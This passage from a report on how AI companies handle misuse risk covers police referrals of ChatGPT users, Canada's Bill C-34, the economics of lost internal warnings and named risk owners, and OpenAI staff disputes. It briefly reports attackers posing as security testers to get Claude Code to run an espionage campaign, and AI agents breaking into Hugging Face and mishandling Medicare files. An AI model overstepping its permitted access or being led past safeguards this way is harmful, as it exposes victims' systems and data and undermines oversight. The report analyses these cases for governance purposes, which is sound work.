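Whether 90 is too many depends on what a wrongful referral involves. If an officer checks a name against police records and makes a tactful phone call, many people would accept 90 such calls for a good chance of preventing a school shooting. If armed officers come to the door at night, 90 visits could do serious harm, and some might end in violence. The company can't control how police respond to a referral, which is a good reason for the direct contacts that O'Leary promised. They let someone at the company explain to a trained officer how worried the reviewers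 are.

A company can also assess risk more accurately instead of changing its threshold for reporting. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the police knew about the firearms and OpenAI knew about the conversations. Each piece of evidence was ambiguous alone, but together they were much more alarming. However, OpenAI couldn't have learned about the firearms without giving the police the user's name, which is most of what a referral does.

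Nobody outside OpenAI can replace the invented figures with real ones unless the company publishes how many accounts its staff review for possible violence, how many it refers to the police and, where the police can tell it, how many of those referrals were justified. Without the last figure, even OpenAI can't know whether 15 to 30 referrals a year was far too few.

### The privacy case against more referrals

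In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (2026), Canadian law professor Michael Geist objects to the monitoring that comes before any referral. He argues that a chatbot conversation is much more like a private message than a public post, since only the user and the provider normally see it. Canada's earlier online harms bill exempted private messages and didn't make companies search for most harmful content. Lawmakers had added these protections after critics objected that a previous plan encouraged surveillance and rapid reports to the police. A duty to report dangerous users would bring that surveillance back, because a company can't find such users without analysing private conversations.

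People also tell chatbots things they would tell almost nobody else. A teenager frightened by his own violent thoughts may ask ChatGPT about them because it isn't a parent or a teacher. If he expects the police to hear about it, he may say nothing, or switch to a model that runs on his own computer and has no reviewers. Either way, he misses a chance to be directed to help, and the company doesn't find out about his thoughts.

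The risk of reporting a user also depends on who receives the report. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users around the world, and a referral that makes sense in Canada could be dangerous in a country where the police torture suspects. Even in a democracy, a company that routinely passes on private conversations could give the police information they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's statement on how its new online safety bill affects constitutional rights, lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights involved.

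These are strong arguments against a broad duty to monitor and report. They are a weaker defence of what OpenAI did, because by the time its leaders considered a referral, software had already scanned the user's conversations and several employees had read them. A referral would have further reduced her privacy, but a company could limit that loss by sending the police a short summary with the most worrying messages instead of thousands of pages.

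The law is also less settled than advocates of confidentiality sometimes suggest. OpenAI relied partly on the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts what certain providers may disclose, to keep the Tumbler Ridge records sealed. The judge ruled that the company had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. If other courts agree, developers will find it harder to argue that the act prevents them from making referrals, and users will have less protection from companies that share too much.

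### Canada's proposed rules

Ta Nea's *Οικογένειες θυμάτων μηνύουν την OpenAI για χρήση του ChatGPT από τον δράστη* (2026) reported that Tim Marple, a former OpenAI employee who now helps run a nonprofit, has called for mandatory reporting. The Canadian government's Bill C-34 does not go that far, but it would create a Digital Safety Commission and require it to publish guidelines on when the operator of a large chatbot should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national police force.

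In the first-reading version of the bill published by the Parliament of Canada, the guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. That wording doesn't mention imminence, so it could cover a person who is months away from an attack. But the bill doesn't oblige companies to follow the guidelines, and it explicitly doesn't require operators to search proactively for harmful content. It exempts private messages on social media from its duties but has no such exemption for chatbots, so Geist's comparison between the two has only partly persuaded the government.

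The disclosure rules may have more effect. Each operator would have to give the Commission its criteria and processes for notifying the police, "if any", along with the number of notifications, the agencies that received them and the circumstances. The public version would leave out the circumstances and anything else about a notification that could harm an investigation. Outsiders could then see for the first time whether, say, one company refers 20 users a year and a similar one refers 2,000. Because of the phrase "if any", a company without criteria could apparently comply by saying that it has none. Operators wouldn't have to say who decides whether to notify the police, though a good description of the process would include this.

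Under the bill, an employee who lost an argument about a referral would get only limited help. The bill lets employees write to the Commission and ask it to keep their names confidential, but their complaints must concern harmful content, harmful behaviour by the chatbot or the operator's compliance with its duties, which don't include referring dangerous users.

The bill would also require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation when a user expresses an intent to kill or seriously injure someone, and direct them to a crisis service where they can talk to a person. This could have changed the hours-long role-play in the Texas case, or at least made ChatGPT stop taking part, without involving the police. According to Mondaq's *Bill C-34 At A Glance*, administrative penalties could reach C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater.

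None of this is in force yet. CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026) reported that a House of Commons committee was still hearing witnesses on 19 November. The new regulator is expected to take 18 months to set up once the bill passes. Until then, each company sets its own threshold for referrals in Canada.

### When the law requires a report

US law removes much of a company's discretion over whether to report one kind of misuse. An online provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes reports on to the police. A company that knowingly fails to report can be fined, while one that reports in good faith has broad protection from lawsuits. The law doesn't require companies to search for the material.

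The center received 36.2 million reports from all sources in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, a fall partly due to a new way of combining duplicates. OpenAI says it made 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, up from 947 a year earlier. At that rate, it made more of these reports in two hours than it made police referrals in a typical year. OpenAI had also gained users, let them upload images in more places and expanded its capacity to review them, so the increase doesn't show that abuse grew eightyfold.

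In a 2024 study based on interviews with police officers, companies and staff at the center, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found that officers were overwhelmed and often couldn't tell which reports might lead them to a child in danger. Many reports lacked basic information. If a company didn't state that an employee had viewed a file, the police might need a warrant to open it. A company can send a report in seconds and doesn't have to investigate it, which can take an officer days.

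A similar duty to report threats of violence would probably work worse. An abusive image is itself evidence of a crime, and software can recognise many known images automatically, whereas a story about a shooting is usually legal and its meaning depends on who wrote it and why. If a company were fined for every missed attacker but not penalised for wrongful referrals, it would have a strong incentive to use the loose test in the example, or an even looser one. Mandatory reporting would settle the argument between OpenAI's investigators and lawyers, but the police, rather than the company, would have to separate real threats from harmless material.

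A similar clearing house for threats of violence could be useful. Its trained staff could compare reports from several companies, notice when the same person had appeared on two services, and discard obvious fiction before police visited anyone. But it would also hold a large file of private conversations about people who had done nothing wrong, which Geist and other critics would reasonably oppose.

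### Reporting an attack already under way

Anthropic faced a much easier decision about a referral in September 2025, when it detected a spying campaign that used Claude Code, its programming tool. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. Anthropic reported that November that the group had pretended to work for a security firm testing its clients' defences. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a few of them. This was misuse because people chose the targets, even though Claude did most of the technical work.

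Anthropic investigated for about ten days. It banned accounts as it found them, notified the affected organisations and shared what it learned with the authorities. The attacks were already happening and had left technical evidence, so nobody had to predict whether the users would commit a crime. Once notified, the victims could protect themselves, for example by changing stolen passwords, whereas OpenAI had no identifiable victim to warn in June 2025. The foreign spy service in Anthropic's case also had a much weaker claim to privacy than the troubled teenager in OpenAI's.

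Anthropic still had to decide when to ban the accounts. If it had banned them all on the first day, the attackers might have returned under new names before anyone understood how far they had got, but each day of investigation gave the attackers more time inside somebody's network. Anthropic didn't name the person who made that choice or the agencies it informed. The case therefore shows that a developer can move from detection to notification within days, but not whether having a named owner made this possible. Nearly all of the public account comes from Anthropic, and some outside security specialists complained that it had published too little technical detail for them to check.

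OpenAI's late notice to Australia about Medicare files was an incident report rather than a referral, because an AI agent caused the incident and there was no malicious user to refer. Some laws set fixed deadlines for incident reports. When a company considers referring a user, it weighs that customer's privacy against someone else's safety. When its own agent has caused the problem, the company has no customer to protect and risks embarrassing only itself, so privacy can't justify a delay.

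## Why warnings are lost between teams and what an owner with authority changes

OpenAI's reviewers spoke up about the Tumbler Ridge account, but many concerns inside companies are never raised. People wait for a colleague to raise the problem, executives discount what they hear from a team they think is biased, and people who report bad news can suffer for it. Economists and psychologists have studied these problems, mostly with simple models and laboratory experiments. Their work suggests that naming a risk owner greatly reduces the waiting, but does much less to reduce the discounting or the fear of reporting bad news unless the owner also has authority.

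### Everyone waits for someone else

Suppose twelve people in several teams notice that a customer is using the company's model to write emails that pose as a hospital's IT department. One report would be enough, but reporting takes an afternoon and may annoy the sales team, so each would rather a colleague did it. Diekmann (1985) modeled this kind of situation as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Everyone gets a benefit v if at least one person acts, and nothing if no one does. Anyone who acts gives up c, which is smaller than v.

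No choice in this game is best regardless of what the others do. If a colleague is going to report, it's better to keep quiet, and if nobody else will, it's better to report. When people can't agree beforehand and all reason alike, each of them reports with whatever probability makes reporting and waiting equally attractive. Reporting gives v − c for certain. Waiting gives v, unless all the other n − 1 people wait too. If each person waits with probability q, the two options are equal when:

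c = v × q^(n − 1)

Solving this for q, and multiplying q by itself once for each of the n people, gives the chance that the warning is lost:

chance that nobody reports = (c/v)^(n/(n − 1))

If the burden of reporting a problem is a fifth of the benefit, two people will each report 80% of the time, and both will stay silent in 4% of cases. With twelve people, each reports only about 14% of the time, and all of them stay silent in about 17% of cases. The chance that everyone stays silent approaches 20% as the group grows. The extra colleagues don't make anyone better off, since each person can expect v − c on average, the same as if they always reported the problem themselves.

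*The voice bystander effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern among employees, using a survey of staff and managers at a Fortune 500 company and two experiments. The survey covered 132 employees and the experiments involved 163 students and 440 working adults, according to Maryland Smith Research's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019). The more widely known a problem was, the less willing each person was to raise it with senior managers. This held even after the researchers accounted for whether people felt safe speaking up and thought it would make a difference, so waiting for others seems to be a separate problem from fear. But the finding is about individual willingness, so a group of twelve reluctant people may still include one who speaks up. Experiments on the game also tend to find more volunteers than the formula predicts, so the 17% is an illustration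 rather than an estimate.

Naming an owner can solve this problem without changing c for anyone. The game also has stable outcomes in which exactly one person reports and the others rely on that person, but people can reach one only if they know in advance who will report. A named owner can't assume that a colleague will report. Even without special powers, she therefore reports whenever v is greater than c, and the chance of silence falls from 17% to zero.

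That assumes she already knows about the emails. If she doesn't, one of the twelve has to tell her, and they face a milder version of the same dilemma, because sending a note to someone whose job is to receive it is easier than interrupting a vice-president. If the burden of speaking up falls from a fifth of the benefit to a twentieth, the chance that all twelve stay silent drops to about 4%.

People who can see what their colleagues are doing may also lose time by waiting for someone else to act. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed a version of the dilemma in which each player decides how long to wait for another to go first, while the delay leaves them worse off. OpenAI's August rule on security alerts carries this risk because three teams share the duty to pause the work. Making one person on duty responsible would remove the reason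 to wait.

The model leaves out much of what makes misuse hard to spot. All twelve people in the example see the whole problem, whereas in practice each team often has only one piece of it. The teams then stay silent because none of them realises there is anything to report, not because they are waiting for each other. An owner helps with this only if her job includes collecting the pieces. In the model, a single report is also enough for success, but in reality an executive may not believe it.

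### When the listener expects exaggeration

A chief executive who thinks the safety team always exaggerates will discount each warning. The team knows this, so it has a reason to exaggerate more. Economists call messages like these cheap talk, because the sender loses nothing by sending them and the receiver can't check them. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much information such messages can carry from a well-informed sender to a receiver who makes the decision. They found that the sender reports only a range in which the truth lies.

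The usual textbook example uses a risk whose severity is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Only the safety team knows the number. The chief executive chooses a response, such as how tightly to restrict the model, and wants it to equal the severity. The team wants it to be higher than the severity by a fixed amount b, its bias. The response may go above 1. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual response and the one it wanted, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

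Let b be 0.1. If the chief executive believed exact numbers, a team that found a severity of 0.5 would report 0.6 to get the response it wanted. She would learn to subtract 0.1, the team would start adding 0.2, and soon she could learn nothing from the numbers. The most the team can credibly tell her is whether the severity is below or above 0.3. She responds to "below" with 0.15 and to "above" with 0.65, the middle of each range. When the severity is exactly 0.3, the team wants a response of 0.4, which is halfway between these two, so it doesn't mind which message it sends. Below 0.3 it prefers the lower response and above 0.3 the higher one, so it has no reason to lie.

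The chief executive pays for this vagueness, because she responds to a severity of 0.35 exactly as she would to 0.95. Her average loss is the sum of the cubes of the two ranges' widths, divided by 12:

(0.3³ + 0.7³) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.031

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared listening to the team and then deciding with letting the team decide. A team that decides for itself has nobody to persuade, so it uses everything it knows and sets the response 0.1 higher than the chief executive wants. She loses the square of this bias, b², or 0.01, which is about a third of what she loses by listening and then deciding. Dessein showed that delegation is better as long as the conflict isn't too large compared with the decision-maker's uncertainty. With a bias of 0.3, delegation is slightly worse. No message from the team is credible, so the chief executive ignores the team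 and always chooses 0.5, at an average loss of 0.083. If she let the team decide, it would set the response 0.3 too high and she would lose 0.09.

Dessein also found that handing the decision to an intermediary is sometimes best, and a risk owner could be that intermediary. The table adds the case of an owner who hears from the team before deciding and prefers a response halfway between the team's and the chief executive's.

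| Who decides | Chief executive's average loss, team bias 0.1 | Chief executive's average loss, team bias 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, after hearing the team | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Safety team | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Owner halfway between them, after hearing the team | 0.018 | 0.066 |

The chief executive might as well let the team decide when the team's bias is small, but letting the owner decide works best when it is large. The team can tell the owner something useful because the owner is more sympathetic than the chief executive, and the owner's bias does only moderate damage. This is probably the best theoretical argument for a named owner, but it works only if the owner makes the decision. If the owner merely passes on the team's warnings, the chief executive will discount them too.

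According to Dessein, a person who delegates a decision is usually worse off keeping a veto, unless their conflict with the team is extreme, plausibly because a team that expects a veto will adjust its proposals to get past it. This would count against OpenAI's arrangement, in which the chief executive can reject any recommendation on a release. But this argument judges decisions by what the chief executive wants, and the team's "bias" is only its disagreement with the chief executive. A hospital's patients might prefer the team's response, and by their standard nothing would be lost by letting the team decide.

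Authority can be partial. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) describes an experiment in which a manager had to choose one of three projects, but only a worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of the situations, they both wanted the same project. In the fourth, they wanted different ones, and the remaining project offered a compromise. The manager could either hear from the worker and decide, or remove some options and let the worker choose from the rest. Managers who delegated removed more options when conflict was more likely, as the theory predicts. A written limit on an owner's powers, such as a right to hold a launch for five days but not to cancel it, similarly delegates a decision with some options removed.

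However, many managers in the experiment kept the decision for themselves, and they learned more from the workers than the simplest version of the theory predicts. Workers nearly always told the truth when their interests matched the managers', and distorted it only when those interests conflicted. This is encouraging for AI developers, because their safety researchers and executives presumably agree about most models. Communication is most likely to fail when a valuable model has an ambiguous test result, which is also when the company most needs it.

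Several of the cheap-talk model's assumptions also don't hold inside companies, often in ways that help communication. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with situations in which people can withhold information but can't lie, because the listener can verify it. Test results are closer to the second case, since a sceptical executive can have someone rerun a test or read the transcripts. A team can still choose which results to show her, but if she has a list of all the tests it ran, she can ask about any missing results.

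The model also assumes that the sender knows everything relevant and the receiver knows nothing. Testers are often unsure what their results mean, and the chief executive may know about a planned feature that they've never heard of. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof note that listening can work better than delegating in such cases. An executive can also usually hear from more than one team. If the product team plays a risk down while the safety team plays it up, the two accounts together may tell her more than either alone. She would lose that comparison if a single owner spoke for everybody. One remedy is to attach the testers' written objections to the owner's recommendation, much as Anthropic sends internal feedback on its Risk Reports to the board.

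### Formal and real authority

A person with written authority may still have little control. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". When a subordinate knows more than the boss, the boss can hold formal authority while the subordinate holds real authority. A boss who understands a case can overrule a bad proposal, but one who doesn't will usually approve whatever the subordinate suggests, for fear of picking something worse.

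In their model, the boss learns enough to judge the case for herself with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. The subordinate really decides whenever he is informed and she isn't:

chance that the subordinate decides = (1 − E) × e

Suppose a chief executive studies one safety file in ten and the safety team understands eight in ten. The team then effectively decides 72% of the cases (80% of the 90% the executive hasn't studied), although formally it only gives advice. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgent decisions both give subordinates more real authority, and a fast-growing AI developer has plenty of both. This also explains how a lawyer who only advises on a referral can in effect decide it.

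A misuse risk team without formal authority can't be sure which of its reports the chief executive will read, and it has less reason to spend weeks on a case if she may set the work aside. According to Aghion and Tirole, giving a subordinate the formal right to decide strengthens the subordinate's incentive to gather information but reduces the boss's control over the result. A head of safeguards who could hold a launch would therefore have more reason to investigate whether a delay was warranted.

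Formal authority also affects what people tell each other. A subordinate whose aims differ sharply from his boss's may tell her less if she has the right to decide, because she could use what she learns to overrule him. If their aims are close, her authority can encourage him to tell her more. Appointing an owner therefore doesn't remove the problem, because testers may now be wary of telling the owner what they find, especially if he came from the product team and they think he wants to launch.

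One of the model's assumptions is badly wrong for a developer with a launch date. Aghion and Tirole assume that no project goes ahead if neither side is informed, which would be 18% of cases with the figures above. But at an AI company the launch often goes ahead unless somebody objects, so when nobody understands the risk, the AI model gets released. Giving the owner a right to object doesn't help in those cases, because the owner doesn't know there is anything to object to. Requiring the owner's written approval of the assessment before any launch would help much more.

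### The cost of bringing bad news

Employees also stay silent when they know about a problem and don't expect anybody else to report it. A simple way to describe their choice is that a person speaks up if:

p × v > c

Here p is the chance that speaking up will change anything, v is how much the person values that change, and c is how much they mind the personal consequences of speaking up. Suppose a tester values a delay to the launch ten times as much as she minds an unpleasant meeting with her manager. She will speak up if she thinks the chance of getting the delay is more than one in ten.

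Most research on employee silence has focused on the risks of speaking up. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees who were also taking management classes. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to raise an issue with their bosses that they thought was important, and only about half generally felt comfortable speaking up. The most common reason they gave for staying silent was fear that others would see them as troublemakers or complainers, which could damage relationships they valued.

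The sample was small, the participants had volunteered, and "at least once" is not a measure of how often people stay silent. The answers about which subjects people avoided are more useful here. Some people could speak to their bosses about a particular task but not about wider problems in the organisation, and more than a third of the sample had kept quiet about the competence or performance of a colleague or boss. A tester at an AI developer might likewise report that a model passed a phishing test but not that a manager had allowed too little time for testing, which makes the result less trustworthy.

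People also soften bad news when they do pass it on. Psychologists call the reluctance to deliver bad news the "mum effect". Milliken and colleagues cite several studies in which subordinates played down negative information when they spoke to superiors. Employees seem most likely to do this if they want promotion and don't trust their supervisor, although the evidence is inconsistent. Each manager between the tester and the chief executive may soften the message further.

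Other research points to p, the chance of making a difference. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology cites evidence that people may stay silent more often from apathy than from fear. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found in three studies, summarised by NYU Stern, that feeling powerless at work was a key factor in withholding concerns. An anonymous hotline does little for such people because it protects them from their manager without changing their expectation that nothing will happen.

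An owner can improve both sides of the inequality. If she doesn't report to the person who wants the launch, telling her is safer than telling one's own manager, and because her job is to hear about this risk, a warning looks less like a complaint. Her authority matters more for p. A tester has more reason to write up his doubts if he knows the owner can hold a launch than if she can only forward his memo. She could also reply to every warning with what she decided and why, so that even people who were disappointed would know someone had read what they wrote.

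### How accountability affects the owner's judgement

Making one person answerable for a risk changes how that person thinks, sometimes for the worse. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. An experiment Tetlock published ten years earlier helps explain why the results vary so much.

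In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their views on four political issues, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some expected their answers to stay confidential. Others expected to defend them to a liberal, a conservative, or someone whose views they didn't know. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts before stating their views, and the rest did so afterwards.

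People who knew their listener's views tended to move towards them. Those who didn't know, and hadn't yet taken a position, thought more evenhandedly and tried to anticipate objections. People who had already taken one mostly looked for reasons they had been right. The study also describes an earlier experiment by Fox and Staw, in which decision-makers were most likely to put more money into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board.

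A risk owner could easily end up in either of two bad positions. If the chief executive has already announced that a model is nearly ready, the owner knows what conclusion she wants. An owner who has approved the safeguards has a decision to defend and may explain away the first signs that criminals are getting past them. A company can reduce the first danger by asking for the owner's written assessment before the chief executive gives an opinion, and the second by having somebody else check the safeguards after release. A secure term of office would probably also help, since the managers with insecure jobs in Fox and Staw's study were the most reluctant to abandon their mistakes.

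Findings from students discussing politics may not apply to executives launching a product, but there is also some evidence from working professionals. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment with advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they felt answerable to, rather than the most accurate information.

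It also matters whether the company judges an owner by results or by how he reached his decisions. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, discuss this choice for intelligence analysts, who also have to estimate rare and hidden threats. Judging people by results can reward luck, since an owner who approves ten dangerous launches may look very competent if no attack follows. It can also make people more cautious without making them more accurate. An owner who expects blame only for missed attacks will hold more launches and refer more users to the police, but he won't be any better at spotting the dangerous ones.

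Judging the process avoids much of this. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, report that it often works better in laboratory experiments, for instance by making people less likely to keep investing in a failing project. But they doubt that the results carry over to organisations. Participants in most experiments didn't know which methods their evaluator would approve of, so they had to think about what they could defend, whereas an employee with an official checklist can just complete it. For misuse risk, a company should probably judge the owner mainly on process but also compare his forecasts with what investigators later find, so that it notices if he follows the process but keeps forecasting badly.

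### How a named owner can make things worse

Once a company has named an owner, the other staff may stop watching. Hussain and colleagues expected the bystander effect to be strongest when an employee's colleagues have good relationships with managers, because it is then easy to assume that one of them will speak. Few people have better access than an official owner, so everyone else may conclude that she already knows. In the earlier example, twelve people without an owner reported the problem about 83% of the time. If all of them fell silent after her appointment, and she noticed only 60% of such problems herself, the company would lose 40% of its warnings instead of 17%. (The 60% is invented, but any figure below 83% would leave the company worse off.)

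The obvious remedy is to require staff, in writing, to tell the owner about a problem even if they think she already knows. She will then receive many duplicates, which are annoying but a fairly small burden. A shared log of the warnings she has received would reduce the duplicates, though people who see an entry may assume it covers everything they know. Letting them add to an existing entry would be safer than telling them the matter is closed.

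The owner can become a bottleneck. An owner who receives twenty assessments a month and has time to read five will delay the rest or approve them unread. If she approves them unread, the people who wrote them are in effect making the decisions, while the records show that a senior person reviewed every case. That is arguably worse than having no owner, because the board may stop asking questions. Everything can also be held up if the owner falls ill or resigns, which is a practical concern given how often OpenAI's Head of Preparedness post changed hands. Deputies with the same written powers would help, as would a rule that lets teams close minor cases without her. She also needs enough staff to check a sample of those cases.

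The company may also make someone answerable for a risk without giving them the power to reduce it. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof cite experiments on people who delegate decisions to shift responsibility, and a chief executive could use a risk owner in the same way. If an attack follows a launch that the head of safeguards opposed, the chief executive can tell the board that he was responsible for the risk. He can protect himself by sending a warning about every model, which teaches her to ignore him, or by avoiding written findings that might later show what he knew. Either response leaves the company with less information than if it had never appointed him.

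Written authority only partly prevents warnings from being lost, because an owner may have the right to hold a launch and still be afraid to use it. Blocking a profitable release will strain the owner's relationships and perhaps reduce their bonus, and if the model was dangerous, nobody may ever learn that the hold prevented an attack. The company could reduce this pressure by making the hold automatic whenever specified evidence is missing and requiring the chief executive to sign a written order to lift it. The owner would then no longer have to start the argument, and the record would show who decided to go ahead.

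## Evidence on whether a named owner improves communication

No published study, including work from 2025 and 2026, appears to have tested whether naming a risk owner improves communication inside an AI developer. A direct test would compare teams that have an owner with similar teams that don't, and count how many warnings reach decision-makers. The nearest evidence comes from interviews with technology workers, statistics on banks, regulators' surveys, the inquiry into a space shuttle accident, and a hospital study that changed how doctors pass on information.

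Experiments are rare in this field. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do "responsible AI" work in companies, a label that covers fairness, privacy, safety and similar concerns. Of these studies, 106 relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Most concerned older predictive systems rather than generative models such as chatbots, and the review names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that still need study. It also urges companies to define roles, decision authority and escalation paths. That advice rests mostly on what staff say they lack, since hardly anyone has tested it by giving these things to some teams and comparing them with others.

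### What technology workers describe

In late 2019, few companies had decided who should do this work. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. One said that new concerns about algorithms were met with the question "Whose job is this?" Eleven volunteered for the work on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Information spread through personal relationships, and several people said colleagues had listened to them because they were senior. One circulated screenshots of a system's bad outputs among influential colleagues to win support. A junior tester with few contacts would presumably have found it much harder to be heard.

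A job title solved only part of this problem. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Colleagues knew whom to approach, but the ethics staff could rarely require a change before a launch, so they had to persuade people. One of them, whom the researchers call Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This probably won her more cooperation, but a manager who hears about a quality problem may not realise that the product could hurt someone.

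Some product teams regarded ethics as "somebody else's problem" and tried to hand all of it to the ethics staff, even when only the product team understood the model. Economic theory and research on bystanders suggest that colleagues may likewise leave risk work to a risk owner once a company names one. Frequent reorganisations also broke the relationships the ethics staff depended on, and one intern had three bosses in three months. Another interviewee, "Dave", left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He expected to be the person who found a serious problem just before a launch, and he had no protection if he reported it. He said people in that position are "often not senior enough to be making those decisions".

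Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The sample may therefore exclude the worst cases or over-represent people with a grievance. The interviews can show how communication breaks down when staff have a title without authority, but not how often this happens.

Much of the communication that works seems to depend on people who took it on unofficially. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, studied 23 practitioners from 17 companies through interviews and workshops. They describe "bridging" work, in which someone explains a fairness problem to colleagues from another profession or reconciles two ways of measuring it. One engineer used spare time to write explanatory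 material for the rest of the team. An owner who only collects reports wouldn't replace this person, because getting a test result to the right lawyer promptly doesn't help much if the lawyer can't understand it.

More companies have since created formal roles, according to the 2026 review, but confusion about ownership persists. For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers building AI agents, systems that use tools and carry out tasks with little supervision. Fifteen said they had limited ownership of risks that came from another team's component or that they thought were outside their job. Six described teams with conflicting priorities. In one case, a developer's agent depended on a tool with a security flaw, but the team that built the tool didn't consider the flaw a priority, so the developer's team had to work around it.

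A named owner might have helped the fifteen by telling them where to take such a risk. With the flawed tool, the other team evidently knew about the problem and ranked it low, so only someone with power over that team's priorities could have changed the result. IBM had an internal AI ethics board at the time, which suggests that a company can have a senior body and still not settle who owns a risk at lower levels. However, the researchers didn't assess how well the board covered agents. The numbers count people who raised a subject in conversation, so they don't measure how common the problem is. Most of the risks discussed were failures of the agent rather than deliberate misuse.

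Studies more closely related to misuse are no more conclusive. *Organization Matters* (2025) examines how organisations affect red teaming, but many of its 17 participants worked at universities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' published frameworks, including on how clearly they define risk ownership. Microsoft, which delegates risk management to designated senior executives, scored 75%. NVIDIA and Anthropic scored 50%, and the other nine scored 25% or less. These scores are based on what companies put in their frameworks, so a company with a low score may have owners it doesn't mention. Nobody has checked whether Microsoft's teams communicate warnings any better than other companies' teams do.

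### Two disputes at OpenAI

In autumn 2026 two disputes at OpenAI became public, one over security warnings and one over the dismissal of three safety researchers. Neither was mainly about customers misusing a model, but both are relevant because staff had already raised their concerns with senior people, so having no one to tell doesn't explain what happened.

On 13 October the US Justice Department announced that agents had arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Former employees were not surprised, according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Staff complained, for example, that anyone with access to the company's code could see sensitive projects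 unrelated to their own work. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed its security programme was working. It said it keeps its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories and now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. It has a named owner for security, Dane Stuckey, who became chief information security officer in October 2024. Some of the warnings date from before he arrived, so they are weak evidence of how well he handles warnings.

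The same report describes how Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, recently took charge of an effort to secure OpenAI's internal systems, and in August he moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one unnamed source. This fits the view that power over staff and budgets matters more than a title. But the move came a few weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an embarrassment of that size might have led any leader to reassign the engineers.

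The three dismissed researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, had argued against new designs for models that would write down less of their reasoning, because such models would be harder to monitor. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Balesni shared a related proposal in an internal channel that included the chief scientist, and discussed his own version with a board member and a senior executive. OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed that the whole industry should keep advanced models monitorable.

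OpenAI suspected the three of leaking secrets about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. It said it dismissed them for breaking "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and not for raising safety concerns. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and they say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the press. Balesni and Korbak said OpenAI's leaders cited their use of disappearing messages on the app Signal. A spokeswoman said the company hadn't approved Signal but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Wang said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email, access she had asked the company to remove nearly a year earlier. The spokeswoman said the access itself wasn't the problem.

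Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but the effect on other staff may not depend on which one is, because people decide whether to speak up based on what they think happened. Korbak said colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and a survey of staff would be better evidence.

A risk owner might have made one part of this dispute less likely. OpenAI had authorised Balesni to discuss a version of his proposal with Greenblatt, and it had put Korbak on the team working with METR on the Hugging Face inquiry, for which METR hired Greenblatt. Korbak has called for clear rules on how staff may deal with outside assessors. An owner with written authority could have specified which subjects and channels were allowed, and answered questions before anyone used the wrong channel. That wouldn't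 have resolved the disagreement over model designs, or stopped a deliberate leak if there was one.

### Risk officers in banks

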